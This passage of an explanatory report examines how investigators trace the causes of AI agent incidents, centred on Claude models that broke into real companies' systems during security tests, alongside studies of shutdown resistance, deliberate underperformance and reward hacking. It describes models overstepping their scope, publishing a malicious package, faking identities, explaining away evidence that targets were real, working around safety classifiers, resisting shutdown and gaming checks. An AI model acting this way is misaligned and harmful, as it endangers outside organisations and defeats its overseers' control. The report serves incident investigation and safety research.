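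These results are strong evidence against the first account, but they do not show that the model's beliefs were irrelevant. A model can write that a target "may be real" while assigning that only a 10% probability, so a large rise in such statements could reflect a small change in belief. Anthropic therefore tried a stronger intervention, adding a line to the tool output stating that the host was live on the public internet and not an emulation. Uploads by the original route fell to 0%, but in 22% of runs the model looked for a simulated place to upload the package.

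Together, the experiments suggest that the model would attack while unsure whether its target was real and stop once it had no doubt that it was, which fits Anthropic's description of the behavior as reckless. A reviewer who had tested only the blunt notice might have concluded that a false belief explained everything, while testing only the subtler cues might have led to the conclusion that the model did not care whether its target was real.

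The researchers also inserted a message from the user saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the message, the model never stopped in the replayed stretch. It stopped in 90% of runs when the message was the last thing it had read, in 55% when it had taken one turn since the message, in 45% after two turns and in 40% after three. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model continues mainly because it was already doing so, and saw the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied in depth.

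All the published rates in this experiment are multiples of 5%, so there may have been as few as 20 runs per version. With 20 runs, a result of 40% is compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 60%. The fall from 90% to 40% would still be convincing, but the differences among the three lower rates could be due to chance. The experiment also doesn't isolate momentum, because moving the message back adds more text overall as well as more of the model's own misconduct. An investigator could separate the two effects by filling the gap with harmless actions.

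### Two models that responded to different cues

Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise covered that company. Anthropic therefore compared a cue about whether the target was real with two cues about authorization.

| Added to the transcript | Any action against the company's system | Changing data, scanning or trying to bypass a login |
|---|---|---|
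| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A domain record showing a years-old business | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the system that it does not permit access | 23% | 2% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

More proof that the company existed made almost no difference, while a sign that the attack lacked permission made a large one. However, the model's reasoning questioned ownership or authorization in only 1.5% of reruns. An organization could conclude that the model respects limits when it sees signs of them but does not check for them on its own.

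The internal research model had stopped its attack when it recognized a real company's name. Anthropic replayed the run from that moment many times, for up to ten actions each, and the model stopped in only 5.5% of the replays. When the researchers replaced the real name with a fictitious one, the rate fell to zero. So the name did matter, but the original outcome was unlikely even with the real name.

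How lucky depends on whether the model's chance of stopping stays the same as it continues, which the experiment did not measure. If every further ten actions gave the model a fresh 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions (1 − 0.945¹² ≈ 0.49). But if a model that has explained away the evidence once tends to do so again, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth, but longer replays would help to answer this.

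Another edit to the instructions allowed the model to end the exercise without penalty if its environment had broken down, provided it explained why. The model then gave up in every run within four turns of finding that its assigned target had shut down. When the replay began later, at the point where the model was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40% of runs. The lack of this option was therefore a contributing condition, and it mattered most before the model had put effort into a theory about its surroundings.

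### Putting other models in the same position

A reviewer may want to know whether the fault lay with one model or whether any model would have done the same. Anthropic replayed a single turn from three decision points with nine models. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its upload, Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, and Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in all of them. But at the point where the research model had begun to attack neighboring systems, Opus 5 almost never held back, while the older Opus 4.6 did so in about 85% of runs.

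No simple ranking of models fits both results. Both also come from an unusual setup in which each new model is given a long record of another model's actions and may treat them as its own. When hospitals judge blame, they similarly ask whether a comparable colleague would have acted the same way, but the colleague they imagine has not already carried out part of the action.

### Rebuilding the whole situation

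Anthropic also built simulated scenarios that each model entered from the beginning, so that it would not inherit earlier misconduct. An AI auditor simulated the environment and tried to elicit bad behavior. One scenario was a security exercise that could not be solved within its stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

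Anthropic reports 150 runs. If each model had 150, the standard formula puts the 95% interval for Mythos 5 at 0.82 ± 1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18 / 150), or about 76% to 88%. The same calculation gives 24% to 38% for Opus 5 and 25% to 41% for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 was clearly worse than both, and its rate was roughly 39 to 59 percentage points higher than that of Mythos 5.1. The intervals for the two newer models overlap too much to rank them.

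The formula assumes that the runs are independent, and they may not be. Suppose the runs came in groups of ten, each group shared one scenario, and results within a group had a correlation of 0.2. The 150 runs would then carry only as much information as about 54 independent ones (150 / (1 + 9 × 0.2)), and the interval for Mythos 5 would widen to about 72% to 92%. An investigator should therefore publish the number of distinct scenarios as well as the number of runs.

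The realism of the tests is a bigger concern here than statistical error. In every run with severe harm, the model had treated something as fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as a simulation in 76% of its harmful runs, and in the other 24% it accepted the infrastructure as real but decided that the people were bots or actors. Mythos 5 was right that the tests were not entirely real, so the newer models' remaining harmful runs may mean that they rationalize as it did, or only that they saw through an unconvincing test. A developer could learn more by giving a model access to real systems that the developer owns and could lose without serious harm, where a claim that everything is simulated would be false.

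Another set of scenarios used ordinary software tasks that a model could finish only by probing the boundary of its test environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none, so the problem also occurs without prompts about hacking. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its released models in all these replications, but according to Anthropic's figures for this one, the older Sonnet 4.6 had a higher rate, 70%.

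### What can distort a replay

In replays of several turns, another Claude model simulated the tools' replies. Simulated replies can be too smooth, contain details that reveal that they are simulated, or leave out an obstacle that would have stopped the agent. An investigator can check for these problems by sending the simulator the original commands and comparing its replies with those in the transcript.

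Earlier misconduct is harder to remove. A model that reads a record of sixty actions in which it broke rules may keep behaving the same way, so a high rate of harm from a late starting point is partly due to the earlier misconduct. Rerunning the agent from several points, including one before the first improper act, shows how much the rate depends on that history.

When Anthropic began the research model's next thought with a statement that the company was real, the model stopped in every run. When the statement said the internet was simulated, the model never stopped. But a neutral opening also raised the rate of stopping, from 5.5% to 14%, so the fair comparison for an edit to the model's reasoning is a neutral opening rather than the untouched transcript.

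*Thought Branches* (2025) compared sentences inserted by hand with sentences a model produced itself. In decision-making tasks, the inserted sentences had small and unstable effects. The alternative is to let the model write many continuations and select those that contain or lack the idea under study. Deleting a sentence once may also achieve little, because the model can express the same idea again a few lines later. The researchers therefore counted how many attempts it took to make an idea disappear and measured its effect only when it was fully absent. In a scenario where models blackmail someone to avoid replacement, sentences about self-preservation had little influence on the blackmail, although a reader of a single transcript could easily take them for the motive.

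Graders and definitions can also introduce errors. At action 67, about 45% of Mythos 5's five-turn replays included an action outside the test environment. In the comparison of nine models, about 77% of its replays from the same point went ahead within one turn. Longer replays should give the model more chances to act, yet they produced the lower rate, so the two experiments probably counted different things. Neither figure is the rate at which Mythos 5 misbehaves. A grader judging what a model did should see only the commands and results, because the model's written reasoning can sway it.

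### Choosing between an alarming and a mundane explanation

Editing prompts has also helped to explain behavior that looked like a wish to survive. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, a paper by Palisade Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, reported that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism. The models were solving a series of maths problems when they were told that asking for the next one would shut down their machine.

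In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested a more mundane explanation, that the model had received conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown. They ran 1,000 episodes of each version with Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted how often it immediately asked for the next problem, the only response they accepted as compliance.

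| Version | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| The same, with a statement that this takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| No clarification, but the shutdown comes after the maths is finished | 100% |

The first figure is low partly because the strict definition counted attempts to submit answers early or save work as failures to comply. The model often made such attempts, so the other 93% of episodes did not all involve sabotage of the mechanism.

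The results with clarified instructions don't rule out a survival motive, because a model with a mild one might also obey a clear order. The last row of the table is stronger evidence, because finishing the maths removes a model's reason to resist if its goal was to finish, but not if its goal was to survive. In that version, Gemini complied every time, and so did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 500 episodes each. With no resistance in those 1,000 episodes, the true rate is probably below about 0.3%.

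The wording of an edit matters a great deal. Palisade tried increasingly forceful instructions, ending with one that put the shutdown above "literally any other instruction", and OpenAI's models still often resisted. When Google DeepMind tested Palisade's clarified prompts in its own setup, they worked less well than DeepMind's prompts. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Whether the models obeyed depended on the strength, clarity and position of the instruction, and they were less likely to obey when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put their standing rules.

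Investigators can agree on the mundane cause of a behavior and still disagree about how serious it is. One commenter on the Google DeepMind post argued that resisting shutdown to finish a task is what researchers have long feared, since being switched off would interfere with almost any goal. On this view, a clear instruction suppresses the reasoning in one case but not in others. The reply was that the experiment showed only a model pursuing its assigned task, and gave no evidence of a general tendency to preserve itself.

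### How much does a successful edit prove?

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes ten alarming behaviors for which researchers later found benign explanations, and calls this kind of inquiry "model forensics". It calls harm a mistake if the system did not realize it was causing harm, and misalignment if the system knowingly acted against the user's intent.

One of its examples tests whether a model was avoiding work or had misunderstood its task. Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, had to add an automatic check to a software library and save a small file. Existing errors in the library blocked the save, and in 13% of runs the model worked around the check, against its instructions, instead of fixing the errors. It cheated less as the number of errors fell, as expected if it was avoiding the work. It never advised others to leave the errors alone, which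 it should sometimes have done if it had misunderstood the task.

The researchers then let Kimi choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. A model that knew it had done wrong might choose the narrow review more often after cheating, but Kimi did not. They concluded that Kimi was avoiding effort and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. They acknowledged that it might have recognized the test or not understood the choice. Incident reviews could usefully change a condition gradually, as the first experiment did, because a steady response to the changes is harder to explain away than the effect of a single edit.

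Investigators disagree about how far such edits can show that a model misbehaved because it was confused. *Why did my model do that* examined models that deliberately did badly on an arithmetic test after reading that a score above 50% would prevent their deployment. The team concluded that DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3 had mistaken the notice for a request to score low. A researcher who had worked on an earlier study of o3 objected that some combination of edits can almost always make misbehavior disappear, so anyone could then claim that the model was confused.

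The team answered that it had not searched for an edit that worked. It had developed its edits on R1, applied them to o3 without adjustment, and ruled out telling a model not to underperform. One edit only added a note that developers had not meant the model to see the threshold. These are sensible rules for investigators. By the same standard, investigators can learn little from Anthropic's reminder of scope about why Mythos 5 started, although the reminder shows how to stop it.

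The critic then supplied further data from runs of 200. In many versions of the prompt that did not mention deployment, o3 still underperformed when a high score threatened its deployment or its knowledge, but not when the consequence was unrelated. The team accepted that this answered one of its main objections. It stood by its view of R1 but said its own conclusion about o3 had been too strong. An edit can show that confusion was enough to produce a behavior in one setting, but ruling out other causes requires a wider set of variations.

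### Looking at the model's internal activity

As a model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. Researchers can examine these for signs of something the model did not write. Anthropic used two tools to do this for the incidents. A natural language autoencoder generates a paragraph describing an activation, and a "template lens" measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually precede a given word.

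In 234 actions, Mythos 5 explicitly described its environment as simulated. For 44 of them (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that something was real, although the model had written nothing like that nearby. The template lens detected words of doubt such as "perhaps" slightly more often in sentences about a simulation than in comparable ones (11.6% of positions versus 8.2%).

This might mean that the model had doubts it did not express. But the autoencoder can invent things, and a description such as "a real Stripe Checkout page loaded" may reflect what was on the screen rather than how the model interpreted it. The 19% figure also needs a comparison. If the tool produced similar descriptions for a convincing test that really was simulated, they would not be evidence of hidden knowledge.

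Anthropic also looked for signs of rationalization in the answers models gave when questioned. It found a stable signal in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless. The descriptions included phrases like "building a justification for continuing", though Anthropic notes that this is also a fair summary of any answer that argues for continuing. For the research model, the signal appeared in 10 of 210 answers in which it said it would not attack a real target and then carried on, and in none of those in which it accepted that the target was real and stopped. If the second group was the remaining 15 answers to the same question, it would contain no signals about half the time even if the underlying rate were the same in both groups.

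Anthropic treats all this as weak evidence, and a reviewer should not base a finding about intent on it. For now, it is probably most useful for deciding where to look. If a tool detects doubt at a particular action, the investigator can replay the run from there and see whether slightly increasing that doubt changes what the model does.

### Searching the training for a cause

Replays can show which conditions led a model to act, but not how it came to respond that way. To find out, Anthropic examined reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks and receives rewards for the results. It used AI classifiers to search the training records for cases in which the model recognized a constraint and then justified bypassing it.

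Classifiers flagged 3.4% of Mythos 5's attempts early in this stage of training, 1.7% in the middle and 2.0% near the end. Most often, in 42% of flagged cases, the model reasoned that the automatic tests would not check something. If training had consistently rewarded such arguments, their share should have grown, and Anthropic concluded that training had not done so. However, a classifier that reads written reasoning would miss a model that had learned to cut corners without writing about it, and a falling average can hide a rise in a few kinds of task.

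A more specific lead came from training tasks in which the model operated mock websites. In some of them, a flaw made the intended solution unavailable, and Mythos 5 tried guessing passwords or inventing card numbers, reasoning that none of it was real. This happened in about 0.025% of all its attempts. Mythos 5 was right that the websites weren't real, but it may have learned to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure. The rate of such behavior in these tasks fell from 0.65% early in its training to 0.14% late in it, which counts against this explanation. Opus 5 finished at 0.21% but did much better in the simulated incidents, so the frequency of this excuse in training cannot by itself explain the difference between the models.

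Anthropic found that it could reduce the problem with training tasks that reward a model for accepting that a legitimate obstacle makes success impossible. While developing Mythos 5, it had trained one version with these tasks and one without. It released the version without them, which its staff found more usable, and now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake. The two versions also differed in how training treated unnecessary questions, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the tasks.

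A later experiment came closer. Anthropic took one saved copy of the half-trained model, continued training it with a broader set of these tasks, and compared the result with the released Mythos 5. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most severely biased reasoning, the saved copy averaged about 5.2, the released model 4.1 and the version with the extra tasks 2.8. This shows that the tasks reduce the bias, but not where it came from.

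Deliberately training a model badly provides another kind of evidence. Anthropic had trained a variant of Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. In a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, the variant attacked in 38% of runs, while none of eight released models did. Reward hacking in training can therefore produce this behavior, but this does not show that it did so at OpenAI.

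The direct test would be an ablation, in which a developer removes a suspected part of the training data and trains again. For Mythos 5, a developer could return to a copy saved before the mock-website tasks, train one branch with them and one without, and test both at the same decision points. Each branch would need several training runs, because training results vary by chance. A negative result would be hard to interpret, because other tasks might teach the same habit.

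The Hugging Face case has an obvious explanation to test this way. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company had trained the research model behind most of the attack for persistence and for collaboration among agents. The agents then persisted for days, and hundreds of them collaborated. This match suggests that the training contributed, but it is easy to see such a match once the outcome is known. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of similar size, accounted for only about 5% of the agents involved, but nobody can compare the two models' rates without knowing how many agents of each OpenAI launched. To get a comparison of rates, OpenAI could train a version of the research model without the emphasis on persistence and run it in an isolated copy of the same environment. It would have to make an exception to its shutdown of the research model to run the experiment.

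## Tracing the conditions that made the action possible

Replays can show that a different tool reply or a clearer instruction would have changed what an agent did. They help less with conditions that never appeared in the transcript, such as a monitor nobody had switched on or a network check nobody had made. Hospital reviewers look for such conditions by starting with the act and then examining its setting.

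### How hospital reviewers look behind an act

Under the London Protocol, reviewers first describe each problem in the patient's care as a specific act or omission. They then ask what contributed to that problem at each of the protocol's eight levels, from the patient to the institutional context. For example, when the junior doctor in the wrong-patient heart procedure kept quiet, the delicate stage of the procedure was a task factor, and any reluctance to question senior colleagues would be a team factor. Reviewers also separate conditions specific to that day from lasting features of the unit, because those features will affect later patients.

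NHS England recommends another model, the Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety (SEIPS), which Carayon and colleagues set out in *Work System Design for Patient Safety* (2006). It places a person at the center of a work system, surrounded by tasks, tools and technologies, the physical environment and the organization. A later version added the external environment, which includes regulators and suppliers. Investigators using SEIPS examine how these elements combine. Infusion pumps with confusing displays may cause no trouble on a quiet ward but become dangerous when one nurse has to set four of them at night.

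*RCA2* adds rules for putting a contributing factor into words. Each causal statement names a cause, its effect, and the event that the effect made more likely. Five rules, which the Department of Veterans Affairs had already used, govern the wording:

- Show how the cause led to the effect.
- Describe what happened specifically, without vague negative words such as "poor" or "inadequate".
- Give the preceding cause of any human error.
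- Give the preceding cause of any departure from procedure.
- Treat a failure to act as a cause only if someone had a duty to act.

### Three types of factor for agents

Ezell and colleagues adapted this approach to AI agents. They describe a chain in which system factors make an agent prone to an incident, contextual factors trigger it, and cognitive errors immediately precede it.

**System factors** stay the same wherever people use the agent. They include the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the scaffolding (the software that connects the model to its tools). A single system factor can cause a class of incidents. In May 2025, a change to the standing instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

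**Contextual factors** belong to the particular use: how someone defined the task, which tools the agent had, and what information reached it.

**Cognitive errors** are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. Ezell and colleagues use the term for visible flaws in behavior and do not assume that an agent thinks like a person.

The types can overlap. For example, a badly specified reward is part of the system, but it also defines the task. Ezell and colleagues advise investigators to choose whichever type helps them find a remedy.

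The cognitive category helps to separate incidents that look alike. Claude Opus 4.7 observed correctly that its target was a real company but misunderstood what it was allowed to attack. Claude Mythos 5's error is harder to classify. It made an error of understanding if it sincerely believed the internet was a simulation, but the replays in the previous section suggest that it would have gone ahead even if it had known the internet was real, which would also make it an error of decision.

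The framework has no category for the organization that runs the agent. The aviation scheme it draws on has separate levels for supervision and organizational influences, but a missing monitor or a misunderstanding with a contractor fits none of the framework's three types well. Hospital frameworks cover the organization but have no natural place for training data, so a reviewer of an agent incident needs both kinds of framework.

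### The Claude incidents, condition by condition

The table below applies both frameworks to the four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The facts come from Anthropic's reports of July, August and September 2026. The last column shows how strong the evidence is that each condition contributed.

| Condition | What happened | Type for agents | Hospital level | Evidence that it contributed |
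|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open internet connection | A misconfiguration left all four test environments connected | Contextual: tools | Technology | Strong: the models could not otherwise have reached outside systems |
| False statement about the connection | All four prompts told Claude it had no internet access | Contextual: information | Task | Mixed: it gave the models a reason to assume a simulation, but signs of a real system did not stop Mythos 5 in replays |
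| No scope | No prompt named the systems in or out of bounds | Contextual: task definition | Task | Strong for why the models continued, weaker for why they started |
| Possibly no permitted solution | The research model's target shut down after 24 hours, and Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own. Opus 4.7 never found the data in its assigned target. Anthropic is unsure what solution the test's designers intended for Mythos 5 | Contextual: task definition | Task | Moderate: three models went elsewhere after getting stuck |
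| No working way to stop | Opus 4.6 tried to abort, but a fault in Anthropic's own test software defeated the command. It tried to give up seven more times | System: scaffolding | Technology | Strong for the research model, which gave up in replays that offered a way out; untested for Opus 4.6 |
| Safeguards off | The models ran without the filters that block hacking in released versions | System: scaffolding | Organizational management | Strong, but the filters would also have blocked the test |
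| Outside partner | Irregular built the environments, and the two companies misunderstood each other about internet access | No clear place | Organizational management | Moderate: it explains the open connection |
| No live monitoring | Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards | No clear place | Organizational management | Moderate: each run left hours in which to intervene |
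| Shared name | The fictional target of Opus 4.7 had almost the same name as a real company | Contextual: information | Task | Moderate: the model cited the name as a reason |
| The models' tendencies | The models read evidence in ways that favored continuing and took risks with other people's systems | System: training; cognitive: understanding and decision | Individual | Strong: other models acted differently from the same points |
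| Gap in earlier tests | Anthropic had never tested an exercise with mixed signs of realism and no permitted solution | No clear place | Organizational management | Weak: such a test might have given a warning |

The contributing condition was that Anthropic removed its filters without putting another safeguard in their place. When Anthropic ran its released filters on the three transcripts it studied in depth, every filter reacted within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack. Leaving the filters on would therefore have stopped the exercise at the start.

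A substitute might have worked better in some cases than in others. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an automatic mode in which a classifier checks each proposed action. The classifier would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. In a few replays, Mythos 5 often tried to work around a denial, though only in simple ways.

Mythos 5 took more than 1,300 actions between committing to its plan and publishing the malicious package, so anyone watching had plenty of time to stop it.

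Earlier runs may also have created a condition for later ones. While attacking the real company, Opus 4.7 found user accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com". CTF stands for "capture the flag", the kind of exercise the model was doing, and Anthropic suspects that other AI instances had left the accounts there. The accounts could have made the company's site look like part of the exercise. A reviewer who examines each run separately would miss this possible link.

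### One poor and one good causal statement

A poor statement for these incidents would be:

> The test environment was poorly configured, and Claude failed to realize that its target was real.

"Poorly configured" does not identify the fault, and the sentence leaves out how the fault led to a break-in. It also ends with the model's error and gives no cause for it. The sentence is false for Opus 4.7, which knew the company was real.

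A better statement takes one condition in one incident, here the research model's:

The test environment shut down the target machine after 24 hours while the run continued, and the instructions gave the model no way to end the exercise. These conditions led the model to look for its target elsewhere, which made it more likely to break into another organization's system.

A reader can check each link in the statement. The transcript records that the model found its target dead at action 486 and then began to search. In replays that offered a penalty-free way out, the model gave up, which shows that the missing exit mattered. The statement doesn't explain why the connection was open, so that needs a separate statement.

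The rule about a duty to act is hard to apply to the missing monitor. Hospitals have long-established duties, such as checking a patient's identity, but developers are still working out which tests they should watch live. A strict reviewer might therefore leave out the missing monitor. It would be more useful to record that Anthropic reviewed a sample of transcripts after the runs had ended and, if the investigation confirms it, that no rule required more.

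### Misconfiguration or misalignment?

People have explained the Claude incidents in two ways. One is that the models did roughly what they were assigned, and a misconfiguration turned an exercise into an attack. Anthropic leaned towards this view in July but changed its explanation after further investigation. The other is that the models were misaligned and the open connection merely exposed the misalignment.

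Misconfiguration explains how the harm became possible, and Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened in sealed environments. But it does not explain why the models acted as they did. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 also took unsanctioned actions in nine of the UK AI Security Institute's 43 runs, where internet access was deliberate. Those runs also lacked the usual safeguards, so they do not isolate the model's tendencies, but they show that accidental internet access cannot fully explain the behavior. Accidental access also cannot explain why different models behaved so differently when Anthropic put them at the same point in a transcript.

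How easily the models stopped is evidence against the misalignment reading. In replays, a message prohibiting access ended every attack by Opus 4.7. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times, which a model determined to attack would be unlikely to do. Even in the institute's tests, Mythos 5 took no unsanctioned action in 34 of the 43 runs. Its tendency to take such actions was real but depended heavily on the situation.

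Giving each explanation a share of the incidents would be a mistake, because the shares can add up to more than 100%. Suppose a break-in requires both an open connection and a model that goes beyond its task. Closing the connection would have prevented every incident, and so would keeping the model to its task. Each condition then accounts for 100% of the incidents, and the shares add up to 200%. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman made the same point about disease in *Causes* (1976).

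By August, Anthropic was describing the incidents as failures of both operational security and alignment. The evidence supports that account better than either explanation alone. The alignment failure also reaches further, because a model's tendency is present wherever people run the model, while an open connection affects one test environment.

### The search for a single root cause

Hospital reviews often fall short at this step. In *The Problem with Root Cause Analysis* (2017), Peerally, Carr and colleagues criticize what they call an unhealthy quest for "the" root cause. Like the London Protocol, they object to the method's name, and they add that reviewers tend to arrange events into a simple sequence. That sequence can then displace a more accurate account in which several conditions combined.

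Reviews of agent incidents show this fault in part, most clearly in first accounts written quickly. Anthropic's July report listed several missing checks but still attributed the incidents mainly to operations. The September assessment named several conditions. On training, however, it reported that it had failed to find a single root cause, although it had found several plausible influences. Finding no single root cause is normal for a complex event, and a reviewer should not present it as a failed investigation.

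The "five whys" technique makes the problem worse. Reviewers ask why an event happened, then ask why again about each answer, roughly five times in all. In *The Problem with "5 Whys"* (2017), Card argues that hospitals should abandon the technique. It forces reviewers down a single path, excluding other possible answers at each step. The number five is arbitrary, and the technique favors the most distant cause even when a nearer one would be easier to change.

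Two reviewers could apply it to the Mythos 5 incident, answer every question reasonably, and finish in different departments:

| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Why did real systems install a malicious package? | The model could reach the real package registry | The model chose to publish the package |
| Why? | The test environment had an open connection | It had concluded that the registry was simulated |
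| Why? | Someone had configured it that way | It explained away signs that the registry was real |
| Why? | Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other | Its reasoning favored finishing the task |
| Why? | Nobody checked the connection before the test | Its training may have lacked enough tasks that reward accepting failure |

Anthropic's reports do not use the technique, but the July explanation mostly followed the first column and the September assessment mostly followed the second. A reviewer can avoid following mostly one column by asking at each stage what else had to be true. The first answer then splits in two, because the package did harm only if the model was able to publish it and chose to.

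### Findings that depend on the investigator

Every investigator starts with some idea of how accidents happen. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009), Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel compared eight Swedish accident investigation manuals. They found that each manual's assumptions about accidents influenced which causes investigators would look for, and therefore which remedies they could propose. For example, a team will look for the step that failed if it sees an accident as a chain of events, but will examine supervision and feedback if it sees the accident as a breakdown of control.

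Agent reviews share this weakness. Anthropic's September report was an alignment assessment that concentrated on the models' behavior, and it found failures of alignment. That does not make the findings wrong, since the replays could have come out differently, but a review that spent the same months on Anthropic's dealings with its contractors might have found contractual and technical failures. Press accounts simplified the cause in a different way. Fortune (2026) described the open connection as a misconfiguration by Irregular, whereas Anthropic had attributed it to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

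Investigators can also agree on what happened but not on why. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because the models detected that they were being tested. If detection is the reason, the improvement may not carry over to real work.

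An organization can reduce this dependence by giving the same records to two small groups, one of engineers who run test environments and one of alignment researchers. Each group should write its list of contributing conditions before seeing the other's. A condition that appears on only one list needs a closer look.

### Neglect of ordinary work

Reviewers usually compare an event with the written procedure, but Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite argue in *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2015) that they should compare it with ordinary work, which differs from the procedure even when everything goes well. Suppose a nurse silences an alarm shortly before a patient deteriorates. A review might call this a deviation, but if the alarm sounds falsely 50 times a shift, every nurse on the ward probably silences it to get the work done, including on days when no patient is harmed.

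Developers studying a model's behavior can more easily avoid this fault because they have transcripts of uneventful runs. Investigators could compare the institute's nine runs that included unsanctioned actions with the 34 that did not. If Mythos 5 also called the internet simulated in most of the 34, that belief cannot explain why only the nine included unsanctioned actions. Investigators could also check whether the nine runs had harder targets, lasted longer or reached a dead end sooner.

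Uneventful runs can also reveal a routine that later becomes dangerous. When Anthropic searched its recent internal tests, it found that models had exploited various faults in the isolation of test environments without compromising any outside system. The incidents were therefore not the only cases in which models exploited a gap in their environment.

People's work has received less attention. Anthropic listed checks that could have prevented the break-ins, such as validating every route to the internet before a test. But it did not describe how its own staff and Irregular's normally confirmed that an environment was sealed, or why their usual practice had seemed good enough.

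Anthropic said more about the staff who review its training environments. By spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. In April it froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for problems ranging from broken tasks to rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Anthropic suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to the incidents, which would make the pressure on reviewers a latent condition in James Reason's sense. The link is still a hypothesis, but investigators could not have formed it by examining only the seven runs.

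### Hindsight bias

Knowing how a case ended changes how experts judge the decisions that led to it. Caplan, Posner and Cheney measured this in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991). They took 21 real cases in which an anesthetic had led to a temporary or permanent injury. For each case they wrote a second version that changed only the outcome, plausibly making a temporary injury permanent or a permanent one temporary. They divided the versions at random into two sets and asked 112 anesthesiologists, who did not know the purpose of the study, to judge the care.

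In 15 of the 21 pairs, reviewers judged the same care significantly more harshly when the injury was permanent than when it was temporary. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing a permanent injury to a temporary one raised it by 28.

People who review agent incidents are prone to the same bias, and a good outcome can mislead them as much as a bad one. In July, Anthropic treated the research model's decision to stop as grounds for cautious optimism. Replays later showed how unusual that ending was.

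Readers who know that the internet was real may make the opposite error, because every doubt the model expressed then looks absurd. The research model had mixed evidence. The security certificates it examined were genuine, but a well-known public storage location was missing and some replies came back implausibly fast. When Anthropic replayed this part of the transcript, the model concluded in 75% of the replays that it was in a simulation.

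Separate copies of the model, which did not know how the run had ended, judged that 66% of the evidence pointed to the real internet, compared with 31% in the original run. This supports the finding that the model's reasoning was biased. Using these copies only partly controls for hindsight, because the people who chose which stretch of the run to study did know the ending.

Developers can do more than hospitals to keep the outcome from biasing reviewers, because a transcript is easy to cut. Reviewers should judge the main decisions from a version that stops before the outcome, and write down their judgment before reading on. An organization could also repeat Caplan's experiment on its own staff and on the AI models it uses as graders. It would write two endings for the same transcript, one in which a real company loses data and one in which the target turns out to be simulated. Separate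 reviewers would each see one ending and rate the same decision. If their ratings differed greatly between the two endings, the organization would have reason to distrust its other ratings.

### Tools that look for one decisive step

Several research groups are trying to automate part of this work with software to find the step where a run went wrong. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* introduced one such tool, AgentRx, along with 115 failed runs annotated by hand. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) expanded the collection to 170 runs.

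AgentRx first converts the log into a standard format. It then generates checks from the tool descriptions, any written policy and the run so far. For example, if an agent tells a customer that 11 types of T-shirt are available, AgentRx recounts them from the data the agent received. It records every violation with the evidence. A language model then reads this record and picks the critical step, which Barke and colleagues define as the first failure from which the agent does not recover. The model also assigns that step to one of nine categories, such as misinterpreting a tool's output or inventing information.

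The table compares the tool with a language model that judged the runs without the added evidence. Both used GPT-5. The last two columns give the share of runs in which each chose the exact step people had marked.

| Runs | Number | Median length in steps | Model alone | AgentRx, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service (τ-bench) | 39 | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Web and file tasks (Magentic-One) | 44 | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
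| Cloud service incidents (Flash) | 42 | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Samples from other datasets | 45 | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

Weighted by the number of runs, accuracy rose from about 49% to 56%. Even this may overstate the tool's benefit, because the best setting differed between datasets and a user would have to choose one in advance. Barke and colleagues also report a 75% average improvement over prior work, but this is a relative gain over a method from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). That paper, by Zhang and colleagues, introduced a similar benchmark called Who&When. The paper's best result for finding the exact step was 14.2%. Accuracy has therefore improved a good deal, and models newer than GPT-5 may do better still.

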